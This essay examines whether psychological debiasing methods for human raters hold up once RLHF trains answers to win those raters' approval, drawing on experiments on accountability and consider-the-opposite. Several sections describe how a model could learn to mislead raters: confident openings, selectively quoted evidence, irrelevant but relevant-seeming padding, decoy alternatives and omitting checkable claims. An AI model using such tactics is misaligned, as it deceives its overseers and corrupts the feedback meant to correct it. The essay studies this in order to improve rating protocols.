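# Do debiasing methods for human raters still work when answers are optimized to fool them?

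## Fixed test items, adaptive answers and three ways to make raters more careful

Debiasing methods are instructions and procedures that aim to reduce systematic errors in human judgment. Psychologists have found that some of them help in some settings. For example, people can judge better when they expect to justify a judgment or are asked to consider that the opposite might be true. Most of these findings come from materials that stay the same whoever judges them, such as essays, trivia questions or job applications.

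Companies that build AI chatbots also depend on human judgment, but the answers their raters judge change over time. They pay people to rate answers from a language model (a program that generates text) and then train the model to produce more of what people rated highly. If raters overrate confident prose, the next model will write more of it. A method that makes raters more careful therefore has to keep working as the answers adapt to the careful raters, which psychologists seldom test. No published experiment appears to have tested accountability or written justification for human raters on answers retrained on those same raters' judgments, so for now the evidence has to come from related research.

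A rater is a person or model that judges answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave paid human raters a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words), a question, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. An adult reading at ordinary speed covers perhaps 700 words in that time, less than a fifth of the passage, so a rater has to rely on the model's argument for the rest.

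Suppose a model is asked why an engineer in a short story sent back a letter unopened, and it picks the wrong reason. An ordinary wrong answer might claim that she was angry with the sender and cite a door she slams on the same page as evidence. A rater who finds the door will see that she slammed it on somebody else, and will reject the answer. After training on thousands of earlier ratings, the model might instead open by flatly stating its conclusion, quote two genuine lines from an old quarrel, and explain why the other option is tempting but mistaken. The claim is just as false, but three minutes may no longer be enough for a rater to discover the error.

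A researcher writes a fixed test item before a study, and the item does not change in response to how raters judge. An optimized answer has been selected or trained to win approval from a rater, or from a model of one. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) criticized accountability research for relying on single sessions and stable tasks, with answers the experimenters already knew. They studied forecasting, where the world changes for reasons unrelated to the forecaster. Optimized answers are a harder case because they change in response to the rater.

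### How ratings become a training signal

The training method behind the example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic steps. A developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare its answers, typically two to the same prompt, and mark which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any piece of text a single score for how good it is. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

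The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split, and when A leads by one point, it predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for truth, so any feature that makes raters prefer A will push r(A) up. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative in the rater's eyes.

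Why use human ratings, then? Where a computer can check an answer, as with many mathematics problems, developers can train on the check itself. Ratings matter most where no such check exists, and people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. (AI systems now do some of the rating, in proportions that the leading companies do not publish.)

Wen and colleagues distinguish correctness, the human rating and the training reward. The developer wants correct answers, but establishing correctness takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human rating comes from a person in a hurry. The training reward is the reward model's imitation of that rating, so it includes the mistakes hurried people make and can add others.

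A little arithmetic shows how those mistakes turn into an incentive. Imagine that a rater simply accepts or rejects each answer and the model earns one point per acceptance. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct, H the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. F is the false-positive rate. The model's average reward is

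pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose half the answers are correct, and the rater accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.60. If the model improves until 60% of its answers are correct, the reward rises to 0.64. If it only gets better at making wrong answers convincing, so that the rater accepts 50% of them, the reward rises to 0.65. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward. On questions that are hard to answer but easy to sound knowledgeable about, seeming correct may well be the easier way to raise it, and Wen and colleagues found that models became more convincing when wrong after RLHF.

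A surface cue is a feature that sways raters without making an answer correct. Lambert mentions several that affect rating data: length, formatting, agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and the opening words of an answer, which can count for far more than they should. Time pressure probably makes this worse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that it encourages snap judgments and that a reward model may learn such by-products of the rating process instead of what people value. They also acknowledge that ratings are probably sound when one answer is clearly better, so the problem occurs mostly in cases like the engineer's letter, where the difference is real but hard to see.

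Developers repeat the cycle. They prefer ratings of answers from their current family of models, and Lambert cites Llama 2, whose developers collected preference data in 14 stages. A developer who changes the rating protocol (the instructions and procedure that raters follow) will eventually train on ratings made under the new protocol. Selecting or training answers again after such a change is re-optimization, and no one-off study of a protocol includes it.

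### What a rater does under each protocol

Accountability is the rater's expectation of having to explain or defend a judgment to someone. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, treat it as a set of variables that specify who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. In the running example, the rater learns before opening the task that a reviewer will ask about some of the verdicts. The task is otherwise unchanged, with the same passage and the same three minutes.

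In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability for decades, said that most forms of it do not improve judgment. By his account, the helpful kind comes before the decision and involves an audience that people respect but whose views they do not know. People tend to drift towards an audience's views if they know them, and once they have committed themselves they put their effort into proving they were right. A rating company that scores its workers by how often they agree with the majority would seem to fail Tetlock's test, since its raters know the audience wants whatever most people would click.

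Chang and colleagues distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, where they answer for whether it was right. In laboratory studies of debiasing, researchers usually use process accountability, telling subjects that the quality of their reasons will be evaluated. Developers will mostly have to do the same, because outcome accountability requires knowing the correct answers, and a developer who knew them for every question would need raters much less.

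A justification requirement makes raters write reasons for their ratings. Experimenters often combine it with accountability, but a rater may write reasons that nobody will read, or expect questions without writing anything down. In the example, the rater cannot record a verdict until they have typed a sentence or two, which uses up some of the three minutes. A rater can satisfy "give your reasons" by paraphrasing the model's argument, but asking for a line from the story that the model did not quote sends the rater back to the text.

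Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to ask how the evidence would look, or what would follow, if the opposite conclusion were true. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed it in *Considering the opposite*, on the theory that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They trace this observation to Francis Bacon. The rater of the engineer's letter would ask, "If the other option is right, and she believed the letter was a forgery, what should the story contain?" and then look for that content. Some versions require more. The procedure in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* has people write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis.

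*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024), a review of the field, lists accountability among the methods that change motivation and consider-the-opposite among those that change how people process information. Accountability gives raters a reason to work harder but no particular advice on how, while consider-the-opposite gives them a procedure but no particular reason to follow it. The review also collects explanations for why considering the opposite works. People may split the difference between two conclusions, become less certain and move toward the middle, or judge each possibility by how easily it came to mind. None of these involves finding better evidence, so a rater could become less certain without catching the mistake about the engineer.

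### Discernment and blanket scepticism

So a fall in the false-positive rate can mean two different things, and we can tell them apart by also checking how often raters accept correct answers. Discernment is how much more often raters accept correct answers than wrong ones, or H − F in the notation above. The figures in this table are invented to show the difference.

| Rating protocol | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (false-positive rate) | Discernment |
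|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Raters reject more of everything | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Raters judge better | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Both changes halve the false-positive rate, but only the one in the last row reflects better judgment. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions under uncertainty, makes the same distinction. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) separates truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true from false, from the acceptance threshold, or how readily someone calls anything true. Tetlock and Mellers apply this to accountability, which they argue can only alter the mix of errors unless it changes what information people process or how they process it. Similarly, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions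 but increase scepticism*, suspected that campaigns against misinformation make people doubt accurate information too.

Stricter raters are sometimes useful, for example where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. But blanket scepticism does very little to improve the training signal. By the formula for average reward, a model that gets ten more answers in a hundred right raises its average reward by a tenth of the raters' discernment. That is 4 points with raters who get no special instructions or who reject more of everything, and 6 points with raters who judge better. Where raters choose between two answers, blanket scepticism has no effect, because a rater who distrusts both still has to pick one.

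### Two expectations

It is reasonable to expect the protocols to help against any misleading answer, optimized or not, because whether a claim about a story is right depends on what the story contains. Polish can sway raters who judge by surface cues, but it doesn't change the story. If accountability or a consider-the-opposite instruction sends raters back to the text, they can see that the evidence is missing, however well the model has written around it. The instructions also don't depend on any particular trick. A warning about long answers goes out of date once the model learns to mislead briefly, whereas "look for what you would find if this were false" does not obviously go out of date. More discerning raters also reward correct answers more, so training on their judgments might produce a more accurate model, and adaptation would then help the developer.

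The contrary view is that the protocols only change which surface cues work. A rater who has to write reasons can get them most quickly from the answer itself, so training would favour answers full of tidy, quotable reasons. A rater who expects questions from a reviewer may look for the verdict that is easiest to defend, and an optimized answer can supply the defence. Tetlock and Mellers list greater susceptibility to weakly informative cues and to plausible but specious reasoning among the perverse effects of accountability. Under consider-the-opposite, if raters judge the alternative by how easily they can imagine it, an answer that describes a feeble version of the alternative first could make it harder to take seriously. On this view, a protocol does well on fixed items largely because nobody wrote those items with the protocol in mind, and re-optimization would remove the advantage.

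Much of the disagreement depends on whether the rater can reach the evidence. A rater who has the whole story and an hour to read it can put extra care into the story, so the case that debiasing will still work looks strong. If the rater has three minutes for 4,000 words, much of any extra care will go into the model's argument, which training has shaped. The result also depends on how hard it is for the model to produce a wrong answer that survives a careful check. This may be so much harder than producing a correct answer that training settles on correctness, or it may take only better-chosen quotations. The difficulty could easily vary with the kind of question, so a protocol might keep half its benefit on one kind and none on another.

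## The consider-the-opposite experiments

In two 1984 experiments with 150 people, Lord and colleagues tested their theory that people overlook opposing possibilities against the more common view that people believe what they want to believe. If the common view is right, people need to be motivated to be accurate, but if the theory is right, most already want to be accurate and need a method. One experiment dealt with evidence on a social issue and the other with impressions of personality.

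*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes the first consider-the-opposite experiment. People with strong views for or against the death penalty read research that seemed to show that it does, or does not, deter murder. In an earlier experiment of this kind, both groups had become more convinced of their own view whichever evidence they read, which psychologists call biased assimilation. This time the experimenters asked some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. They asked others to check, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue".

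Participants who were asked to be fair were as biased as the people in the earlier experiment. Those who considered the opposite rated the studies they agreed with no more highly than those they disagreed with, and their views did not become more extreme.

The instruction that worked asks readers to imagine that the study's method had produced the opposite result and check whether their rating changes. A rater could do much the same with a model's argument by asking whether it would seem as good if it ended in the other option. But this test targets bias that comes from the reader's own preferences. The rater of the engineer's letter has no stake in why she sent it back, and the error is in the text. The experiment also measured even-handedness rather than accuracy. A reader who rates two bad studies as equally good has overcome biased assimilation but is still wrong about both. The experimenters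 chose the materials in advance, and nobody had anything to gain from keeping the participants biased.

The second experiment is closer to a rater's work because it concerned how people look for evidence. Someone who suspects that a new acquaintance is an extravert tends to ask questions that would confirm it, though questions that might reveal an introvert would be more useful. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) count this experiment, too, as a success for the strategy. Again the task was fixed, and no interviewee was trying to pass for an extravert.

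The idea that people leave out the opposing case unless prompted predates 1984. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they spend their effort justifying the answer they have chosen. They gave people two-answer questions, much like the ones Wen and colleagues gave their raters, and had them write reasons for and against each answer before choosing. Writing reasons against the chosen answer lowered people's confidence in it. This helps someone who is too confident, but a rater can lose confidence and still choose the wrong answer.

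### Objections to a suggested price

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that the person has just considered. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a number that a wheel of fortune had supposedly picked, and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower. People who saw 65% then estimated 45% on average, and people who saw 10% estimated 25%. Later experimenters tried offering a prize for the best estimate and warning people about the effect and its direction, but neither helped.

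Mussweiler and colleagues proposed an explanation for why considering the opposite reduces anchoring. In their account, a person asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first tests whether it might cost exactly that, thinks of a Mercedes or a BMW, and still has those cars in mind when giving an estimate. Asking for reasons why the number is wrong should bring cheaper cars to mind as well. Lord and colleagues explained bias the same way, but in less detail about what happens in memory.

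The participants were 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter brought a dented ten-year-old Opel to each garage and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told half of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and the other half 5,000. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy it for 3,300 and sell it for 4,500. With half of each group, the experimenter added that a friend thought 2,800 too low or 5,000 too high, and asked for arguments against his figure. The experts then gave their own estimates.

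| | He suggested 2,800 marks | He suggested 5,000 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objections requested | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Objections requested | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Asking the experts for objections removed two thirds of the gap. The figures are rough because each group had only 15 experts. Mussweiler and colleagues concluded that some distortion remained.

The experts raised an average of 2.67 objections to the high figure and 1.33 to the low one. The low figure was close to what they thought the car was worth anyway (their estimates averaged 2,999 marks), so there was less to say against it, and asking for objections moved their estimates by only 263 marks, compared with 433 for the high figure. Among the experts who heard the high figure, those who raised more objections tended to give lower estimates, although the correlation fell just short of the usual threshold for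 significance.

The experimenter had no reason to want a high valuation, and he used the same two figures at every garage, whatever the previous mechanic had said. A real owner would have wanted a high valuation and could have chosen a figure to get one. If an owner visited hundreds of garages, always asked for objections, and kept whichever opening price worked best, he would probably end up with a figure well above the car's value but not so far above it that a mechanic could easily explain why it was too high. No one ran that experiment, but training on ratings works roughly this way.

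In a second study, 31 students estimated how likely it was that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run. They first compared each likelihood with 20% or 80%, numbers that the experimenters said they had drawn at random. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none. Estimates moved towards whichever arguments the students had listed, and the gap between the two starting numbers did not shrink reliably. So listing arguments corrects a judgment when the arguments point against its bias, but Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a note that it can also make an accurate judgment less accurate.

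Raters don't know which way they are mistaken, and many of the answers they see are correct. If they argue against every answer, they will move away from the correct ones too, which may produce the blanket scepticism described earlier. Discernment improves only if raters can find objections to wrong answers more easily than to correct ones, as they probably can when the wrong answers are ordinary ones.

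Later research broadened the strategy but did not settle how reliable it is. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed that imagining any plausible alternative outcome works, not just the opposite one, and tested this in three experiments. This is convenient for raters because an essay or a piece of medical advice seldom has a clear opposite. *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019), a systematic review, identified only one study of consider-the-opposite in social work, and that study found no effect on people's decisions.

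### When objections are hard to find

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) showed that considering the opposite can make bias worse. They studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one could have predicted it. The usual remedy is to think of other ways the event could have turned out. The researchers suspected that people also notice how hard this is, and that those who struggle may conclude that there are few alternatives.

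Fifty-six students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, and then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. On average, students who did not know the outcome gave the losing side a 55% chance of winning. Those who listed two ways gave it 45%. Those asked for ten listed about seven and gave it 24%, so they were much more certain of the result than the students asked for two, despite listing over three times as many reasons to doubt it.

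A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group who learned the outcome and listed nothing, and asked everyone how likely the actual winner had been to win. Students who didn't know the outcome said 48% on average, and those who knew it but listed nothing said 58%. Students who listed two alternatives said 54%, and those asked for ten said 68%. Asking for ten alternatives clearly backfired in both experiments. The evidence that a short list helps is weaker, because 54% was not reliably different from 58%.

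Difficulty seems to explain the backfire. Students rated the longer task as much harder, and the harder they found the listing, the more inevitable the outcome seemed (a correlation of 0.78). In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, the backfire also occurred when people contracted their brow muscles, as one does when concentrating, while thinking about alternatives. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports the backfire again for a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election, with lists of four and twelve. In that paper, the backfire disappeared, and the trend even reversed, when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

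The Gurkha experiments used a scenario from a 1975 study whose author was not trying to make alternatives hard to imagine. The difficulty came from the number of alternatives the experimenters asked for. An optimized answer could instead be written in a way that makes objections hard to find.

None of these experiments used optimized answers, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A rater who looks for an objection and finds none is normally right to trust the answer a little more, because correct answers tend to be harder to fault. Training can weaken that connection. If raters look for objections before they decide, the wrong answers that earn high ratings will be the ones that are hard to object to, and training will produce more of them. A model that already dismisses the other option could also learn to leave out the claims that are easiest to check. The rater of the engineer's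 letter might spend a minute skimming the story for any hint of a forgery, find none, and become surer of the wrong answer than if nobody had asked them to look.

Asking raters for one or two objections is safer than asking for many. A developer could also tell raters that a failed search may only mean that three minutes was too short, which resembles the explanation that removed the backfire in the later experiments. But raters who are told this all day may start to distrust every answer, including correct ones.

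### Does the training last, and does it carry over?

A single laboratory session also differs from a rating job in that raters work for weeks on changing material. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviewed the evidence on whether training against bias lasts and carries over to different tasks. Of the 52 papers it found, only 12 measured bias at least two weeks after the training or on a realistic task unlike the training. Nearly all of these used video games or instructional videos, and they covered much the same few biases. Most found that the games still reduced bias after the delay, typically eight or twelve weeks. Only one tested real transfer. The review concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially helps people in real life, and it noted that researchers may have left studies that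 found no effect unpublished.

That one study was *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). Graduate students at the business school HEC Paris played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game put them in situations that provoke confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, then showed them where they had gone wrong and how to look for evidence against a hypothesis. In the same weeks they also solved a business case in class, some before playing the game and some after. No one told them that the two were connected.

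In the case, students decide whether a racing team should start a race in cold weather, at the risk of engine failure. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The prize money favours racing, and students can see the danger only by comparing two graphs drawn to different scales. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The effect was about the same whether students had played the training game 11 days earlier or six or seven weeks earlier.

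*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* first described this as a 29% reduction. The journal's abstract now gives 19%, which is what the two percentages imply. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students for whom the training carried over, and called it a low number. It is the relative fall in the share who chose to race, and the absolute fall was 13 percentage points.

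Their other criticism is better founded. The game taught students to look for evidence that would refute a hypothesis, which also helps in solving the case, so the students may have learned a useful trick without becoming less biased in general. A useful trick might be enough for raters, as long as it keeps working.

The design also has weaknesses. The students chose when to play, so they were not randomly assigned to be trained before the case, and the trained students scored slightly higher on a test of how readily people question their first answer. Sellier and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for this, including among students who had played within a day or so of the case. A harder problem is that the correct choice was also the cautious one. The researchers checked whether the training had only made people more conservative, and found that the students' confidence in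 their decisions did not account for the effect. But confidence is not the same as caution, and a single case in which caution is correct cannot show whether the training improved people's judgment or only made them more cautious. A test of raters that used only wrong answers would have the same flaw.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average, against 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23 against 1.08). Both groups paid about as much attention to temperature. The authors warn that the students may have written their reasons afterwards to justify a choice already made. If the reasons do reflect how the students decided, the training made a tempting conclusion less persuasive without helping them find more evidence against it. That could help a rater resist a confident answer, but it would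 help less when the rater needs to find a line in the story that the answer leaves out.

The Carter Racing case is the only material here designed to mislead. It was written in 1988, long before the training game existed, so it was meant to fool people in general and could not have been tailored to defeat the training. In that respect it resembles a chatbot answer optimized against raters who had no special instructions. An answer optimized against trained raters would be harder to judge correctly.

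A later meta-analysis by Tangen, Saeri and colleagues covers debiasing training in educational settings more broadly. Across 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants, the average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations (plausible range 0.14 to 0.39), enough for the typical trained student to do better than about 60% of untrained ones. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects of more than 0.8 standard deviations, still present at least 16 months after a college class had ended.

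For raters, transfer is a more serious worry than forgetting, because a developer can show the instruction with every answer. Each round of re-optimization gives the same raters a new kind of answer to judge with the same instruction. These answers change in whatever ways get past the raters, whereas the new tasks in transfer studies differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the training.

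### What this implies for adaptive answers

These experiments are good evidence that people often leave out the opposing case unless someone asks for it, and that a specific request can make them supply it where appeals to fairness, warnings and prizes have failed. There is no obvious reason this should change when a trained model writes the answer.

The experiments show little about how much of an opposing case a person can come up with, because the participants either had what they needed or could make it up. The mechanics had the car in front of them and knew from years of experience what such cars sell for. Students with no special knowledge of Nepal could still invent ways for the Gurkhas to win. A rater who has read a fifth of a story can draw objections only from that fifth or from the model's argument. Someone else can search for objections, such as an opponent in a debate, but the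 opponent's arguments may be optimized too.

We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the benefit would survive re-optimization. Asking the mechanics for objections moved them less when the suggestion was plausible and they had little to say against it. So if raters who consider the opposite find fewer objections to wrong answers with each round of training, the instruction is probably losing its effect, even if they follow it as carefully as before.

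## The accountability experiments

In the experiment with the dented Opel, the experimenter asked the mechanics for objections. People who only expect to have to explain their verdict may go back over the evidence, or they may guess what the questioner would like to hear. Small details of the setup seem to determine which they do.

In Philip Tetlock's 1983 experiment, participants read the evidence in a murder trial and then judged the defendant's guilt. Everyone read the same evidence, but some read the incriminating part first and others the part that favoured the defendant. Participants who did not expect to have to justify their verdicts gave too much weight to whatever they read first, a common bias that psychologists call the primacy effect. The order made no difference to participants who learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdicts. Those who learned this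 only after reading still showed the primacy effect.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability* that accountability also improved people's memory of the evidence. This result and the failure of the late announcement suggest that accountability changed how people read. If it had only made them more careful about what they said, the late announcement should have helped too.

An optimized answer can open with its conclusion, and a rater who expects to be questioned might well resist that opening and weigh what follows. But Tetlock varied only the order of the evidence, and his participants saw both sides of the case. The writer of an answer also chooses what to leave out, so a rater who weighs everything in the answer evenly will still miss a line in the story that the answer omits.

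The murder trial had no correct verdict to compare people with, but Tetlock and Kim (1987) used a task with right answers in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*. They showed people how real test-takers had responded to 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same test-takers' responses to 16 others. Some participants knew that their predictions were anonymous. Others learned, either before or after seeing the first 16 responses, that they would have to justify their predictions. Those who learned this beforehand predicted more accurately than both other groups, and their confidence was more realistic. They also described the test-takers in more complex terms, and Tetlock and Kim's analysis linked the gains to this more complex thinking.

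Other studies have not always found this gain in accuracy. Ruscio (2000) tested 112 people on clinical prediction, the kind of forecast psychologists make about patients. Accountability made their confidence ratings more realistic under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. More realistic confidence may be of little use to a developer who records only which answer the rater chose.

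### Would a paid rater benefit?

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research to find out when accountability reduces bias, does nothing or makes bias worse. From that review, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, pick out two conditions for accountability to help people: they are told early that they will be held accountable, and they do not know their audience's views. Tetlock also gave both conditions in his interview.

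A rating company can meet the timing condition at no cost by putting the announcement at the top of the task. But it can undo the benefit by having a reviewer query a verdict the rater has already given, because the rater then has a position to defend. The rater also learns to expect queries about later answers, so the damage may be limited to the disputed verdicts.

The audience's views are harder to hide. In another of Tetlock's 1983 studies, summarized in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, some people had to explain their opinions to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative. They moved their stated positions towards that person's and did not think more deeply. People who did not know the listener's views kept their positions and seemed to anticipate a critic's objections.

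A new rater may start in the second group, but a month of written guidelines, corrections and quality scores has probably moved them into the first. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, argue that this difference makes the laboratory results a poor guide to workplaces. Experimenters usually don't tell participants what counts as a good way to decide, so participants look for a method they could defend to almost anyone. Employers instead write procedures down and teach them to newcomers, who can then satisfy a reviewer by following the approved procedure whether or not it works.

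A developer cannot keep its guidelines secret from raters, because they need to know what a good answer is. But it could hide what the reviewer thinks of any particular answer, for example by rotating reviewers and never showing raters the majority verdict. That would preserve some of the raters' uncertainty about the reviewer's views.

Those rules are a particular problem when answers adapt. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* reports experiments in which people made predictions from several cues, and concludes that process accountability encouraged them to conform to the prescribed rule when they should have departed from it. Suppose the guidelines recommend answers that quote the source, because quotations used to be a good sign. Once training has filled wrong answers with quotations, the rule is out of date, but a rater who has to defend how they reached each verdict has a good reason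 to keep applying it.

Raters also need to believe that someone will review their ratings. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) warns that people feel less answerable when nobody has said who will check their work. People who rate answers through an online platform may not know the reviewer or the company that will use their ratings, so a notice that work "may be reviewed" might not mean much to them.

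The way people are asked to explain their decisions may also matter. Patil and colleagues point out that many laboratory participants expected an interview with a researcher who wanted to hear how they had decided, which could have made them feel like valued contributors. "Help us to understand why you see things as you do" is more respectful than "justify your views", and people tend to react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent. Nobody has worked out how much of the laboratory benefit came from participants feeling respected. Raters who can lose their jobs over a review are unlikely to see it as friendly interest in their reasoning.

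The reviewer also has to want accuracy. Chang and colleagues note that forecasters accountable to an audience that rewarded humorous explanations would write humorous ones. A reviewer who reads a rater's reasons but not the story will reward reasons that sound good, and the model's argument supplies those.

Even an ideal reviewer can correct only certain errors. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability has reduced bias only where people were neglecting relevant cues and not paying attention to how they were deciding. That condition fits a rater who has noticed a contradiction in the story but is letting a confident tone outweigh it, rather than one who has three minutes and never reaches the page with the contradiction.

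### More weight for irrelevant details

Using more of the available information does not always help. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that the more complex thinking behind Tetlock's earlier successes would do harm when most of the information was useless. They studied the dilution effect, people's tendency to make weaker predictions from good evidence when it comes with irrelevant facts.

In one experiment, 160 students predicted the grade point average of a student called Robert. Some read only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read facts such as that he played tennis three or four times a month, described himself as cheerful, or had never dated one person for longer than two months. In a preliminary test, at least 80% of a separate group had rated each of these facts worthless for the prediction. Further groups read more evidence that pointed the same way as the study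 hours, such as his interest in his courses, or the opposite way.

Half of the students knew that nobody, including the experimenter, could trace their answers to them. The other half expected to discuss their impressions in a taped interview. The experimenters told everyone to predict the university's average of 3.0 if they found nothing useful, so a prediction's distance from 3.0 shows how much weight the student gave the evidence. Each figure below is an average for 20 students.

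| What students read about Robert | Distance from 3.0, no interview expected | Distance from 3.0, interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and contrary evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant facts weakened the anonymous students' predictions by 45% and the accountable students' predictions by 82%. The accountable students' predictions were almost the same as the one the experimenters had told them to give if they knew nothing. A second task, judging how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, produced the same pattern.

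Caution about the interview probably doesn't explain this result. In the other rows, accountable students were as bold as the rest when they had only the study hours, and bolder when they had several good reasons to be. Their notes suggest that they were trying to use everything. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and so of poor grades, and another took his short relationships as evidence of emotional instability. Tetlock and Boettger found that students with more complex notes made weaker predictions in the irrelevant-facts condition, and that this complexity explained part, but not clearly all, of the effect of accountability.

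Suppose the rater of the engineer's letter finds the passage in which she slams the door on somebody else. A rater who expects no questions may treat that as decisive. One who expects to account for the whole answer may also weigh the two genuine lines from the old quarrel, her habit of working late and a remark about the weather, and become less sure that the answer is wrong. Dilution by itself only moves the rater towards the middle. But when a rater with no strong view must choose between two answers, something small, such as a confident tone, can tip the choice.

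Tetlock and Boettger chose useless facts that pointed to no particular conclusion. The writer of an answer can choose irrelevant facts that seem to support its conclusion, and training on ratings would favour whichever ones raised the ratings. But irrelevant facts weaken good evidence in either direction, so a model that padded every answer would make its correct answers less convincing too. Padding helps mostly where the real evidence is against the answer, so a model could exploit it only if it could partly distinguish weak answers from strong ones. If it padded mainly the weak ones, raters might learn that padding is a bad sign, provided that someone told them when they had been wrong.

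Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to their own interpretation. People rarely mention irrelevant things in conversation, so the students could reasonably assume that an experimenter who mentioned tennis had a reason to, which would make them sensible rather than biased. Tetlock and Boettger also predict that the effect should disappear when a fact is absurdly irrelevant, such as one about methane storms on Jupiter.

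The objection is more worrying than reassuring for raters, because giving a speaker the benefit of the doubt works well when the speaker is trying to inform, but badly when details were selected in training for their effect. An optimized answer also wouldn't mention Jupiter. Training would tend to favor details that look relevant enough for a conscientious rater to spend time on, and the experiment didn't measure how strong their effect would be.

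A model could also exploit the pressure on raters to justify their judgments. Patil and colleagues cite research in which pressure to justify procedures made people more vulnerable to the decoy effect, where adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the first two makes that one more attractive. A model could introduce a reading of the story that is similar to its own answer but worse, then reject that reading. This would give the rater an easy reason to offer a reviewer ("the answer considered something similar and improved on it") without teaching the rater anything about the engineer.

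### Accountability among people who rate things

Evidence from people whose work resembles rating is more mixed than the early laboratory results. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. They judged 12 advertisements privately, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Only some of them expected to have to account for their predictions.

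When they were accountable, research and account staff, whose supervisors favour numbers, gave the data more weight, while creative staff, whose supervisors favour empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Accountability might similarly make doctors who rate medical answers and teachers who rate lesson plans rely more on their own profession's habits, and a model trained on their ratings would then learn to appeal to those habits.

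When the research was a poor guide, accountable staff relied more on their own judgment. They discounted the kind of weak evidence that Tetlock and Boettger's students had failed to ignore, perhaps because, as professionals, they could recognize weak research. But accountability also made the staff more confident, regardless of their accuracy, whereas it had slightly lowered the students' confidence. If a developer asks raters how strongly they prefer an answer, unjustified confidence could give their mistakes more weight.

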